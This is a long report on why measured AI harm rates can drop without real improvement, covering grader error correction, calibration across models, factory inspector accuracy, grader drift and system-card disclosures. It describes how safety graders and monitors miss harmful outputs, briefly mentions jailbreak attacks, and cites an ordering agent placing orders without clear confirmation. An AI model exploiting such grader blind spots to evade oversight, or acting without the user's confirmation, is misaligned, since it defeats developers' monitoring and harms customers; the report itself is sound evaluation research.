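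Pinterest's practice reflects the same difficulty, that the correction works least well where developers need it most. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, and applies the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. This rule is not unreasonable for either grader. It would correct the rate from Grader A, whose readings are badly biased, even though the corrected rate is imprecise. It would leave Grader B's rate uncorrected, where the correction would work better but matter little.

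Labels collected before the drop can bias the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled outputs have a different harm rate from the new ones, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the better choice after a real improvement, because last month's labels come from outputs with a higher harm rate. If the grader has changed, neither method works with old labels, and the developer needs new ones from the week of the drop.

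### One calibration for two models

A developer can use a grader's error rates from one model to correct another model's harm rate only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both. Developers rely on this assumption whenever they correct a retrained model's harm rate with the sensitivity and specificity measured on the previous version, which saves the cost of new human labels.

Fiedler tested this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using wrong answers to stand in for harmful outputs. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two others judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer, without seeing the answer given. The exam has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth.

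Gemma 3 answered 23.4% of the biology questions wrongly and Qwen 2.5 answered 28.2% wrongly, so Gemma was better by 4.8 percentage points. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, made Gemma look 12.7 points worse. Fiedler then corrected both models' rates using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers, which made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The same correction with the other judge made Gemma look 22 points worse, again with an interval that excluded zero.

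The main reason was that Mistral Large wrongly rejected about 1% of Qwen's correct answers but 25% of Gemma's. The correction subtracted Qwen's 1% false-alarm rate from Gemma's measured error rate of 30%, then divided the remaining 29 points by a J of 0.38. This gave a corrected error rate of about 75%, although Gemma's true error rate was 23%.

Fiedler's algebra shows why the correction could not have fixed the comparison. When both models share one calibration, the floor cancels and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. J lies between 0 and 1 for any grader better than chance, so the correction can make a difference larger but can never reverse its sign. If a harm rate falls because the grader has become more lenient towards the new model, correcting both versions with the old error rates will make the apparent improvement even larger.

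The size of the mistake follows from the same formula. Let ΔSe and ΔSp be the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the new model minus those on the old one. The corrected rate for the new model is then off by

[p·ΔSe − (1 − p)·ΔSp]/J,

where J comes from the old calibration. When p is small, even a slight difference in specificity can outweigh everything else. For Grader A, a rise of one percentage point in specificity shifts the corrected rate by −1.12 points, more than twice the true harm rate. Halving the sensitivity shifts it by only −0.25 points.

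Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. In biology they clearly did. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, so the shared calibration passed the check. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate in mathematics, but the shared correction put it 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Passing the check is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration when the models are close in accuracy.

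Separate calibrations removed the confident error, but the resulting estimates were not very informative. In biology, with Mistral Large as judge, the Rogan–Gladen interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave the correct direction but overestimated Gemma's advantage, at about 14 points instead of 5.

These judges were poor, with J between 0.09 and 0.67 in the two subjects, and a good harm grader should do much better. Its errors would be smaller, but when harms are rare, smaller errors are enough to distort the measured rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly applies error rates from a calibration set built around AI-written reviews to pairs of human reviews, and calls the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

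### A grader that flagged nothing

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report the extreme case, a measured rate of zero. They study mistakes in food and drink orders, not harmful outputs, but the measurement problem is the same. Their employer runs an AI agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms. For the study, a test program generated conversations with a Singapore coffee brand's agent, half in English and half in Mandarin, most with five to nine customer messages.

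A language model graded each conversation, giving a separate pass or fail for whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone of voice, and personalised the service. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate determined whether the conversation passed overall.

The gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The readers also identified seven recurring patterns of failure that an earlier review had not found. In that earlier batch, the gate had caught two of nine patterns, or 22% (95% interval: 6% to 55%).

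Graders could spot many of the defects only by reading several messages together. A customer might ask what is in the cart, mention a dairy allergy and then tell the agent to confirm the order. To judge the agent's reply, a grader has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart. Other failures included phantom items in the cart, orders the agent placed without clear confirmation, and clearly confirmed orders it failed to place.

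The judge had flagged many of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a suspected-bug note for 125. Of these notes, 114 described a fault in the confirmation step or the cart, but the rubric had no category for either, and the judge marked 113 of them as failures of brand voice. None of the notes affected the final verdict, because the gate did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a fixed rule. In an older set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded.

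The gate's sensitivity to these defects was thus practically zero. In the misclassification formula, Se = 0 and Sp = 1 give a measured rate of zero whatever the true rate p, and the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. If the developer assumes a positive sensitivity instead, the numerator is Sp − 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative however many defects there are. A measured rate of zero is informative only if other evidence shows that the grader would have flagged a problem. With a confirmed sensitivity of 90%, for example, no flags in 100 independent conversations would put the true rate below about 3%.

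Zhang and colleagues also estimate how much a gate undercounts when it does flag something. If it flags 10% of conversations and catches about a fifth of the defects, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on the gate's specificity. They present this only as an order of magnitude. They never measured the specificity, and their sensitivity figure counts recurring patterns of failure rather than individual conversations, which the formula requires.

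The count of 23 defects comes from a single analyst. When two people independently labelled another 80 conversations, they agreed on 72, but one found 15 defects and the other 9. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed, so the human count is more likely too low than too high. The test program also generated many conversations of the kind the gate handles worst, and the gate would probably have caught a larger share of the problems in ordinary orders. Neither limitation changes the finding that the gate's verdict did not depend on the judge's scores.

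One advantage of false alarms is that they show a grader is still working. Grader A should raise about 60 a week even for a harmless model, so a week without flags would reveal that the grader was broken. Grader B should raise only two a week. If its model really became harmless, 13.5% of weeks would have no flags, and those weeks would look the same as weeks when the grader had stopped working.

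## Why human inspectors pass bad items, and how they are trained and checked

Montgomery's warning about low points assumes that factory inspectors make mistakes, and they make many. But a steady rate of mistakes doesn't produce a low point. If inspectors miss a fifth of the defects every day, the centre line of the p-chart already includes those misses. Inspectors cause a drop only when they begin to miss more defects or reject fewer good parts. This change can happen overnight or take months, depending on the cause.

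### How accurate inspectors are

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* puts typical error rates for visual inspection at 20% to 30%. Only very simple tasks have error rates as low as one in a thousand. In liquid penetrant testing, where a dye seeps into surface cracks and makes them visible, inspectors detect only about half of the flaws. Misses are much more common than false alarms.

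Judi See, who studies human performance at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a summary of that review, reports that there is no defect that every inspector finds, and that an inspector's ability to detect defects changes over time. The second finding matters more for a chart, because a steady error rate would not distort comparisons between weeks.

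*Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) tested 82 inspectors who check parts for nuclear weapons. After training to 90% accuracy, they examined 100 small foil tabs for tears, creases, misplaced marks and other faults, at about a minute per tab. In early results, accuracy ranged from about 10% to about 90%, depending on the type of defect. In the finished study, inspectors rejected on average 85% of the defective parts and 35% of the acceptable ones.

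So false alarms can outnumber misses where a missed defect could be disastrous. If 5% of the tabs on a production line were defective, inspectors like these, with a 35% false-alarm rate, would reject 37.5% of all tabs, and nearly nine in ten of the rejected tabs would be good. Training that cut the false-alarm rate to 10% would lower the measured defect rate to about 14% without any change in the tabs.

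### What can make the measured rate fall

Poor training, one of the two causes in Montgomery's warning, makes inspectors differ from one another. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry from 1950, worked out how much this matters. Suppose m inspectors each check g items, σ² is the variance of a single result, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same inspector. According to Deming (1972), in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions*, the variance of the overall defect rate is

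(σ²/mg)·[1 + ρ(g − 1)].

This is the design effect again, with results grouped by inspector instead of by prompt or user. If each inspector checks 51 items, a correlation of 0.04 between results from the same inspector triples the variance. Deming considers a correlation that low an achievement, and says few training programmes reach it.

If a factory chose a new crew at random every day, a correlation of that size would put a point below an ordinary lower control limit about one day in 24, compared with one in 740 for identical inspectors. Most factories use the same people from day to day, so the centre line already includes the differences between them, which don't show until somebody leaves or changes shift. Even then the effect may be small. Suppose four inspectors share the 400 parts a day from the first p-chart example, where 5% are defective and the lower limit is 1.7%. If a newcomer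 who passes everything replaces one of them, the measured rate falls only to 3.75%, still above the limit. Poor training can more easily cause a low point when one person does most of the inspection or the whole crew has just learned the same wrong rule.

A gauge can lose calibration overnight, and the error then affects every part it measures. Suppose a shaft may be at most 20.05 mm thick, and the shafts average 20.00 mm with a standard deviation of 0.03 mm. A correct gauge rejects 4.8% of them. A gauge that reads 0.02 mm too low rejects only those thicker than 20.07 mm, or 1.0%. But if the specification also sets a minimum of 19.95 mm, the same gauge rejects good shafts near that minimum, and the total rejected rises from 9.6% with a correct gauge to 16.9%. Miscalibration therefore produces a falsely low reject rate mainly when the specification has a single limit, or when nearly all the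 defects lie on one side.

See reviewed records of exceptions to specifications that involved inspection. Some came from equipment faults, including problems with calibration and with the fixtures that hold a part in place. Others came from procedures that were unclear, misread by inspectors, or wrong for the job. Deming argued that replacing people with instruments does not remove the problem, because an inspection result is only "marks on paper" either way, and a different apparatus would have made different marks.

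Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures*, the acceptance inspection part of its handbook, says that checking a sample is usually more accurate than checking every item, because inspectors are less prone to "inspection fatigue". It adds that products that have passed 100% inspection sometimes contain a surprising number of defects, but gives no figures. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours of continuous inspection, and report that too little time per item leads to misses and too much leads to false alarms.

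Inspectors get tired every day, so the usual rejection rate already reflects tiredness. Tiredness can cause a sudden drop in that rate if the factory lengthens shifts, speeds up the line or moves from sampling to full inspection. A plot of rejections by hour would show the rate falling during a shift, which a daily average hides.

Inspectors' standards drift most easily when the specification depends on judging appearance. In *Solder Joint Failure Detection*, Keller (1989) investigated failed joints in missile systems and commercial communication products. Inspectors had judged the joints by qualities such as brightness, smoothness and evenness, and Keller found that their verdicts were subjective and varied widely between inspectors. An inspector with no fixed example of "smooth enough" is likely to compare each joint with recent ones. The measured rate then falls gradually over weeks, which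 is more likely to produce a long run of points below the centre line than a single low point.

Pressure to report good numbers can begin on the day a manager announces a target. Joseph Juran, an engineer who wrote a standard handbook on quality, used the word "flinching" for recording a borderline reading as just inside the limit. Flinching is visible in a plot of the measurements, because readings pile up on the acceptable side of the limit and almost none fall just beyond it. A p-chart plots only the fraction of items that fail, so flinching appears there only as a lower failure rate.

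*Out of the Crisis* (Deming, 1986) also includes the story, which Wheeler credits to Chambers, of the inspector who falsified a factory's figures to keep it open. Deming explains that the inspector was afraid and was protecting 300 jobs. The falsified figures made the chart too flat, with no low points. Falsification causes a sudden drop only if the pressure to falsify starts or grows during the period charted.

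An instructor's comment on the website of the trade magazine Quality Digest describes something close to an experiment with the red-bead exercise, in which volunteers scoop beads from a box and inspectors count the red ones as defects. None of the first 30 to 40 groups taught by the instructor's team tried to cheat. Then, in one class, the inspectors began reporting low counts and the workers pocketed red beads, until the foreman had to keep a separate tally. Over the next 50 to 60 classes, the team alternated between honest management and management that openly pocketed money. By the instructor's account, people cheated in every class with dishonest management and in none of the others. The account is from memory, and the instructors knew which kind of class they were teaching, but chance is unlikely to explain so complete a difference.

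Managers can also reduce the number of recorded defects by removing inspectors. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) describes a company that removed eight of its ten inspectors. Its recorded defects fell, but customers then began returning products with claims. A p-chart is partly protected against this because it divides the defects by the number of items inspected, so the fraction falls only if the two remaining inspectors have to hurry and miss more defects.

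### When defects become rare

A real improvement can itself change how people inspect. Two laboratory findings about this point in opposite directions.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures crowded with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to say that nothing is there.

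David Levari and colleagues found that people can also widen a category as its members become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), people saw a long series of dots ranging from very blue to very purple and said whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money for consistent answers. People also widened their categories of threatening faces and unethical research proposals when those became rare.

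Suppose a factory cuts its true defect rate from 10% to 1%, and its inspectors behave like the people in Wolfe's experiment, missing 16% of defects before the improvement and 30% after it. The measured rate falls from 8.4% to 0.7%, a twelvefold drop, although the true rate fell only tenfold. Suppose instead that the inspectors still miss 16% of defects but start rejecting 3% of good parts because small blemishes now look serious to them. The measured rate then falls to 3.8% instead of 0.8%, which makes the measured drop about two-fifths smaller.

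The effect that Wolfe and colleagues found therefore exaggerates a real improvement, while Levari's hides part of one. Both begin with defects becoming rarer, so neither produces a drop in the measured rate without a real one. Feedback seems to influence which effect appears. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that people who received feedback after every answer became less willing to report rare targets, whereas people without feedback became more willing. Factory inspectors seldom learn at once whether a verdict was right, which would make them more likely to widen what they count as a defect when blemishes are plainly visible. But they also have to find a defect before they can judge it, and they still miss defects when they look less carefully, so both effects could occur on the same production line.

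### Training inspectors and checking their work

Boundary samples are physical examples of the worst part that is still acceptable and the least defective part that must be rejected. Inspectors need them for defects like the folds at the edge of the foil tabs in See's study, which were acceptable or a reason for rejection depending on their size. At a plant in Kansas City, See observed inspectors comparing parts with these samples and searching for one type of defect at a time. Keeping a sample beside the work limits drift in the inspector's judgment, because the inspector compares each part with the same object every month. A sample doesn't help with defects the inspector never notices, and it can fade or wear.

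A qualification test uses items whose correct verdicts are known. Candidates have to be tested on the actual work because aptitude tests predict so little. See and colleagues report that in studies of more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy. The examiner has to score defective and acceptable items separately, because if one item in ten is defective, a candidate who accepts every item gets 90% right.

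These tests identify inspectors who never learned the standard, but a short test gives only a rough result. If a candidate finds 18 of 20 defects, the score is 90%, and the 95% confidence interval for that person's sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. The test is also a poor guide to how an inspector will perform when tired and unobserved, with defects much rarer than in the test.

A supervisor can measure inspectors' performance during ordinary work by secretly adding known defective parts to the line and counting how many they catch. The supervisor then removes all the planted parts and leaves them out of the p-chart. Suppose inspectors normally catch 80% of defects and the supervisor plants 25 a week. They will catch 13 or fewer in only about 0.15% of weeks, which is close to the probability that a stable process produces a point below an ordinary lower control limit. If they start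 catching only 40% of defects, they will catch 13 or fewer in 92% of weeks. If the measured defect rate drops but the catch rate does not, the inspectors are unlikely to be missing more defects than before.

Seeding can also counteract the effect of rarity. In a later study with baggage X-rays, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep detecting targets when these became rare again. But seeded defects don't measure false alarms, so they can't show whether the measured defect rate fell because inspectors rejected fewer good parts. They also test inspectors only on the kinds of defect that somebody thought to plant.

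In an agreement study, two or more inspectors judge the same parts without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose two inspectors check 200 parts with these results.

| | Inspector B rejects | Inspector B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector A rejects | 8 | 8 |
| Inspector A passes | 4 | 180 |

They agree on 188 parts, or 94%. Most of that agreement would occur even if their verdicts were unrelated, because both pass nearly everything. A rejects 8% of the parts and B rejects 6%, so by chance they would agree on 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.94 = 87% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the inspectors actually fill:

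κ = (0.94 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87) = 0.54.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When defects are rare, kappa depends heavily on how chance agreement is estimated. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, mention a different statistic for inspectors, Gwet's kappa. With this statistic, the estimated chance agreement for these parts is only 13%, and kappa is 0.93. The lower figure is the better guide for a defect chart, because both inspectors rejected only 8 of the 20 parts that at least one of them rejected.

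Deming recommends making such comparisons continuously. The supervisor picks about one item in 100 at random, and every inspector tests it. With five inspectors, this adds four inspections per hundred items. The defect rate includes only the verdict of the inspector who would have tested the item anyway. The other verdicts show which inspectors have drifted and need retraining.

Deming and Morris Hansen used this method on buried gas pipe in Ohio. Four inspectors rated the pipe's condition at 640 planned digging points, and all four independently examined about one hole in 20 as a control. The supervisor could stop the work at any time to retrain them. Hansen and Deming found no significant difference between the inspectors' results and pooled them, but the check was weak with only four inspectors. In one of their comparisons, the variance was 2.3 times that expected from identical inspectors,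 and a ratio that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

Agreement studies can identify inspectors whose verdicts differ from the rest, but not errors that all the inspectors share. Two inspectors who have both learned to pass the same flaw can still have a perfect kappa. If the whole crew had changed together, comparing their present verdicts with their earlier ones on the same stored parts would reveal the shift.

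Having the same inspector classify each part several times and taking the majority verdict removes most errors caused by momentary lapses, but not those caused by misunderstanding the standard. A study by See tested a version with fewer repeat inspections, in which a second inspector rechecked only the parts that the first had judged with low or medium confidence. Early results suggested that this might help, but the finished study found it neither effective nor efficient. One limitation is that the second inspector never sees mistakes that the first made with high confidence.

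Using several inspectors who work independently protects against one person's misunderstanding or lapse. Maisano and colleagues found that a majority rule works well even when inspectors make many errors, whereas requiring unanimity is too severe unless errors are very rare. Suppose each of three inspectors misses 20% of defects and wrongly rejects 2% of good parts. Under a majority rule, they miss 10.4% of defects and wrongly reject 0.12% of good parts. If a part needs approval from all three, they miss only 0.8% of defects but wrongly reject 5.9% of good parts. Neither rule helps with an error that all three share, such as one caused by bad lighting or a mistake in the written specification.

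Switching to the majority rule can also cause a sudden drop in the measured defect rate. With a true defect rate of 1%, a single inspector from this example would report 2.8%, mostly because of false alarms, while the majority rule would give 1.0%. On a control chart of 2,000 parts a day, the lower limit would be about 1.7%, so the measured rate would fall below it as soon as the factory introduced the better method.

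## Graders that change while the model stays the same

A factory usually knows when it replaced an inspector or adopted a majority rule. An automated grader can change without anyone marking the date on the chart, because it is a chain of software parts, some of which the developer may not control.

### The parts of a grader

When a language model does the grading, a program assembles a prompt from the rubric, the output to judge and usually the request that led to it. The model reads this prompt and writes a verdict, which may be a label such as "harmful" or a score from 1 to 5. A parser, usually a few lines of code, extracts the label or score from the text. A threshold then converts any score to harmful or acceptable.

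Simpler graders lack some of these parts. A keyword grader searches an output for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any output without one as harmful. A safety classifier is a model that only labels text, and its definition of harm comes largely from its training data. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) and found classifiers in 39, language-model judges in 35 and keyword graders in 14. Some papers used more than one type.

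The underlying model is often the part of a grader that the developer controls least. Many developers rent the model from a provider and request it by name, and the provider may later give that name to a newer version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that from 6 August, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to a new model in ChatGPT but still to the July version in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI announced that change, but if a provider doesn't, the developer sees only a change in the harm rate. Using a fixed, dated version avoids this problem until the provider retires it.

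A fixed model can give different verdicts when the software around it changes. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that a grader built on the model Gemma 2 9B gave different labels to 9 of 332 responses that it graded twice. The causes included filler added to process texts of different lengths together and a duplicated marker at the start of the text. Two other graders gave every response the same label both times. A discrepancy of 2.7% is larger than many harm rates, although changes in opposite directions would partly cancel in the overall rate.

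Attackers often disguise a harmful request as a role-play or a coding task, so a developer can write the grader's prompt with either the disguised request or the plain one behind it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, tried both on the same saved outputs from one attack. The grader was the HarmBench classifier, which checks whether an output clearly carries out the requested behaviour. Its verdicts differed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on which version it received.

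A narrower rubric directly lowers the harm rate. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced BabyBLUE, a grader that also checks whether dangerous instructions are factually correct and whether harmful code works. For one attack on the model Vicuna 7B, the harm rate was 58% with the HarmBench classifier and 27% with BabyBLUE.

Whether the narrower definition is better depends on what the rate is for. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance (the model did what the request asked) from consequence (the output could cause harm). A bomb recipe that doesn't work shows compliance but has little consequence. A developer estimating present danger has reason to leave it out, but one checking whether the model still refuses such requests has reason to count it, since a more capable successor might get the recipe right.

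The definition of harm can also change without anyone editing the rubric. In the review by Wan and colleagues, 5 of the 76 papers developed their own definition, 23 gave none, and 18 left it to the grader. If the definition comes from the grader, it may change when the grader is updated.

Editing one number, the threshold at which a score counts as harmful, can change the measured harm rate. Wan and colleagues applied two thresholds to the same scores from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. With their 1,040 outputs, a p-chart centred on 4.6% has a lower limit of about 2.7%, so raising the threshold would by itself produce a clear signal. Another judge scored from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the threshold, because most of its scores were near 0 or 10. Similarly, a new limit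 on scratches in factory inspection changes the rejection rate much only if many parts have scratches close to that limit.

A parser can cause a false drop in the measured harm rate if it counts verdicts it doesn't recognize as "not harmful". Suppose it looks for the word "harmful" and counts everything else as acceptable. If an updated grader starts writing "unsafe" instead, the measured harm rate falls to zero.

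The grader may also refuse to grade an output because it is dangerous or offensive. These refusals are likely to fall mostly on harmful outputs, so a few are enough to distort the rate. If 2% of outputs are harmful and an otherwise perfect grader refuses to judge half of them, it refuses only 1% of all outputs, but the measured rate falls to about 1%. A developer who counts refusals separately can at least report that the rate is between 1% and 2%.

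### How far the rate moves when only the grader changes

The clearest evidence comes from grading the same saved outputs more than once, since the tested model then can't be the cause of any difference. Wan and colleagues did this with eight graders. They attacked two older Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, by sending each one 520 harmful requests with an optimised string of characters added to the end. For the same Llama 3 responses, the HarmBench classifier gave a harm rate of 1.9% and OpenAI's moderation tool gave 7.7%. Wan read and labelled all 1,040 responses from the two models and put the Llama 3 rate at 5.0%.

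All eight graders agreed on 89% of the 1,040 responses, passing 918 and flagging 10. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that Wan had labelled harmful. High agreement between an old grader and a new one is therefore weak evidence that the measured harm rate will stay the same.

Newer graders also disagree. *X-AgentRed* (2026) tests AI agents that act across a person's online services. It compares harm rates from two graders, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on the same scenarios.

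| Tested model | Graded by Claude Opus 5 | Graded by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 52.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.0% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.4% | 19.6% |

Switching the grader from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 would cut GPT-5.6 Sol's measured harm rate by about half but slightly raise Claude Opus 4.8's, so no single conversion factor can correct for the switch. Graders with similar totals can also disagree about individual cases. For Claude Opus 4.8, 28.4% of scenarios were flagged by at least one grader, but only 7.6% by both. Opus 5 was the stricter grader for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from the same maker. This could be favouritism, but four models are too few to tell.

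Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite two more extreme cases, both from studies published in 2024. In the first, Mei and colleagues tested an attack that rewrites harmful requests in persuasive language. A keyword grader gave a harm rate of 0 for every model, while BabyBLUE gave up to 0.43 for OpenAI's GPT models. In the second, a study of jailbreaks by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, a rule-based grader put the harm rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the order reversed, to 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. These figures show how strongly a harm rate depends on the grader, but they come from deliberate attacks on models from 2023 and 2024 and are not estimates of how often today's models do harm.

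The exact zeros for every model look more like a fault in the grading program, or missing results that someone recorded as zeros, than a real disagreement about harm. A keyword grader counts every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, so it tends to give high rates. For most other attacks, it gave the highest rates of the three graders that Mei and colleagues compared. If the zeros are an error, the case is a better example of what can go wrong with a parser than of differences in judgement.

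Large differences usually persist when the grader changes. Wan and colleagues also tested a method that disables a model's tendency to refuse, and all eight graders scored it 58 to 91 points more effective than the string of characters. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, replaced its grader, gpt-5-nano, with gpt-5-mini and re-graded the stored responses. The harm rates fell, but the direction of every comparison stayed the same. A panel of four graders also agreed on the direction, although they differed on whether to count a response that contained the runnable structure of an attack without its harmful content.

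This stability doesn't help a developer compare two points on a chart if they changed the grader in between.

### Missing more harm or raising fewer false alarms

Human labels can show whether a new grader lowers the measured rate by missing more harmful outputs or by raising fewer false alarms. The table uses Wan's labels for the 1,040 responses, of which 48 were harmful and 992 acceptable.

| Grader | Harmful responses missed | False alarms | Measured harm rate |
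|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword grader | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |

A developer who replaced Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, with the HarmBench classifier would see the measured harm rate fall by about half, from 65 flagged responses to 33. Of the 32 flags that disappeared, 18 would be harmful responses that the new grader missed and 14 would be false alarms from the old one. The new grader would catch fewer harmful responses, but a larger share of its flags would be correct.

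A change of grader can also greatly reduce sensitivity while barely changing the measured harm rate. Replacing the keyword grader with OpenAI's moderation tool would lower the rate only from 6.5% to 5.6%, well inside the control limits, but missed harmful responses would rise from 7 to 35. Extra false alarms would offset most of the additional misses.

Fixing false alarms can make the measured rate less accurate. The moderation tool flagged 40 of the Llama 3 responses, but 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. The tool grades the response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. If a developer filtered out refusals before grading, the measured rate would drop from 7.7% to 1.5%. This would improve specificity, but the rate would move from 2.7 points above Wan's figure to 3.5 points below it, because the tool caught only 6 of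 the 26 harmful responses.

Mei and colleagues give an example in which the measured harm rate fell almost entirely because a different grader raised fewer false alarms. Human experts judged 90 of 200 outputs harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 20 of these and raised 40 false alarms, for a measured rate of 55%. BabyBLUE missed 22 and raised 11 false alarms, for a rate of 39.5%. BabyBLUE flagged 31 fewer outputs, and false alarms accounted for 29 of that difference.

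That result depends on what the experts counted as harmful. If they had included dangerous instructions with factual errors, some of the 29 would have been new misses instead. Narrowing a rubric always creates this ambiguity, because the outputs it no longer counts as harmful are misses under the old definition and corrected false alarms under the new one. A developer therefore has to choose one definition before asking whether the grader now misses more harmful outputs.

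False alarms have a much larger effect in tests that make many attempts at each request and count the request as a failure if the grader flags any output. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false alarm in K attempts as 1 − (1 − f)^K, where f is the grader's false-alarm rate. With 50 attempts and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a perfectly safe model would fail on 39% of requests. With a rate of 0.1%, it would fail on 5%. The real effect would be smaller, because a grader's mistakes on similar answers are rarely independent.

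### What developers disclose about revised graders

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, that their grading changes. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones. Its earlier card for GPT-5.6 carries nearly the same warning. OpenAI did not estimate in either warning how far the changes moved the scores.

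Some revisions change the categories or the test set. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged "harassment" and "hate" into one evaluation because they overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test. A merger alone can create a drop. Suppose a model fails 12% of harassment tests and 4% of an equal number of hate tests. The merged category has a failure rate of 8%, so the harassment rate would appear to fall by a third. OpenAI had also noted in the GPT-5 card that its models scored almost perfectly on the standard set of disallowed requests, which no longer gave a useful signal of small changes, so it also uses harder tests based on real conversations.

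Anthropic published enough results for readers to see how large a revision can be. For the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, it replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader of single requests. The old grader gave mostly extreme scores. The new one gives more in the middle of the scale, so it catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed. For longer conversations, Anthropic replaced both the grader and the model that plays the user, and adjusted a few rubrics. It then reported new results for older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it first tested for a card in February 2026.

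| Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 card | Claude Opus 4.8 card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to single harmful requests | 0.62% | 1.82% |
| Refusals of single benign requests | 0.41% | 0.40% |
| Inappropriate handling of child-safety conversations | 5% | 5% |
| Inappropriate handling of suicide and self-harm conversations | 2% | 30% |

Anthropic cautioned that the single-request scores might "differ slightly" from earlier ones. That description fits the share of harmless responses, which fell by 1.2 points, but the harm rate nearly tripled. Reversing the revision would make harm appear to fall by about two-thirds. Anthropic did not publish the grader's effect separately, and the set of harmful requests had also grown from 15 policy areas to 16.

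The rise from 2% to 30% on self-harm is too large to be chance, even with margins of error of 4 and 13 points. The new grader model is unlikely to explain it alone, because the child-safety result did not change. Changes to the self-harm rubric or to the simulated users are more plausible explanations. In February, Anthropic's experts had already found that the model that scored 98% had problems the automated criteria did not cover, such as late or missing referrals to crisis services.

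Other revisions have had little effect. In its later card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic revised Opus 4.8's share of appropriate responses in self-harm conversations from 58% to 61%, a change well within the margins of error. It attributed such differences to "routine evaluation updates" but did not give the effect of each update.

Comparing scores across cards can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had a harm rate of 0.37% on single requests in the February card, and Opus 4.8 had 2.02% in its own, which looks like more than a fivefold increase. A fairer comparison is with Opus 4.7, which Anthropic re-graded with the same new grader used for Opus 4.8. Its harm rate was 2.57%, so Opus 4.8 was a modest improvement on the model before it.

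## A fixed grader that misses more when the model changes

A developer can rule out a grader change by freezing the grader's model, prompt, rubric and threshold. But the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it catches, can still change because it also depends on what those outputs look like. If a retrained model's harmful outputs differ in style or subject, the same grader may catch a smaller share of them, and the measured harm rate would then fall further than the true rate.

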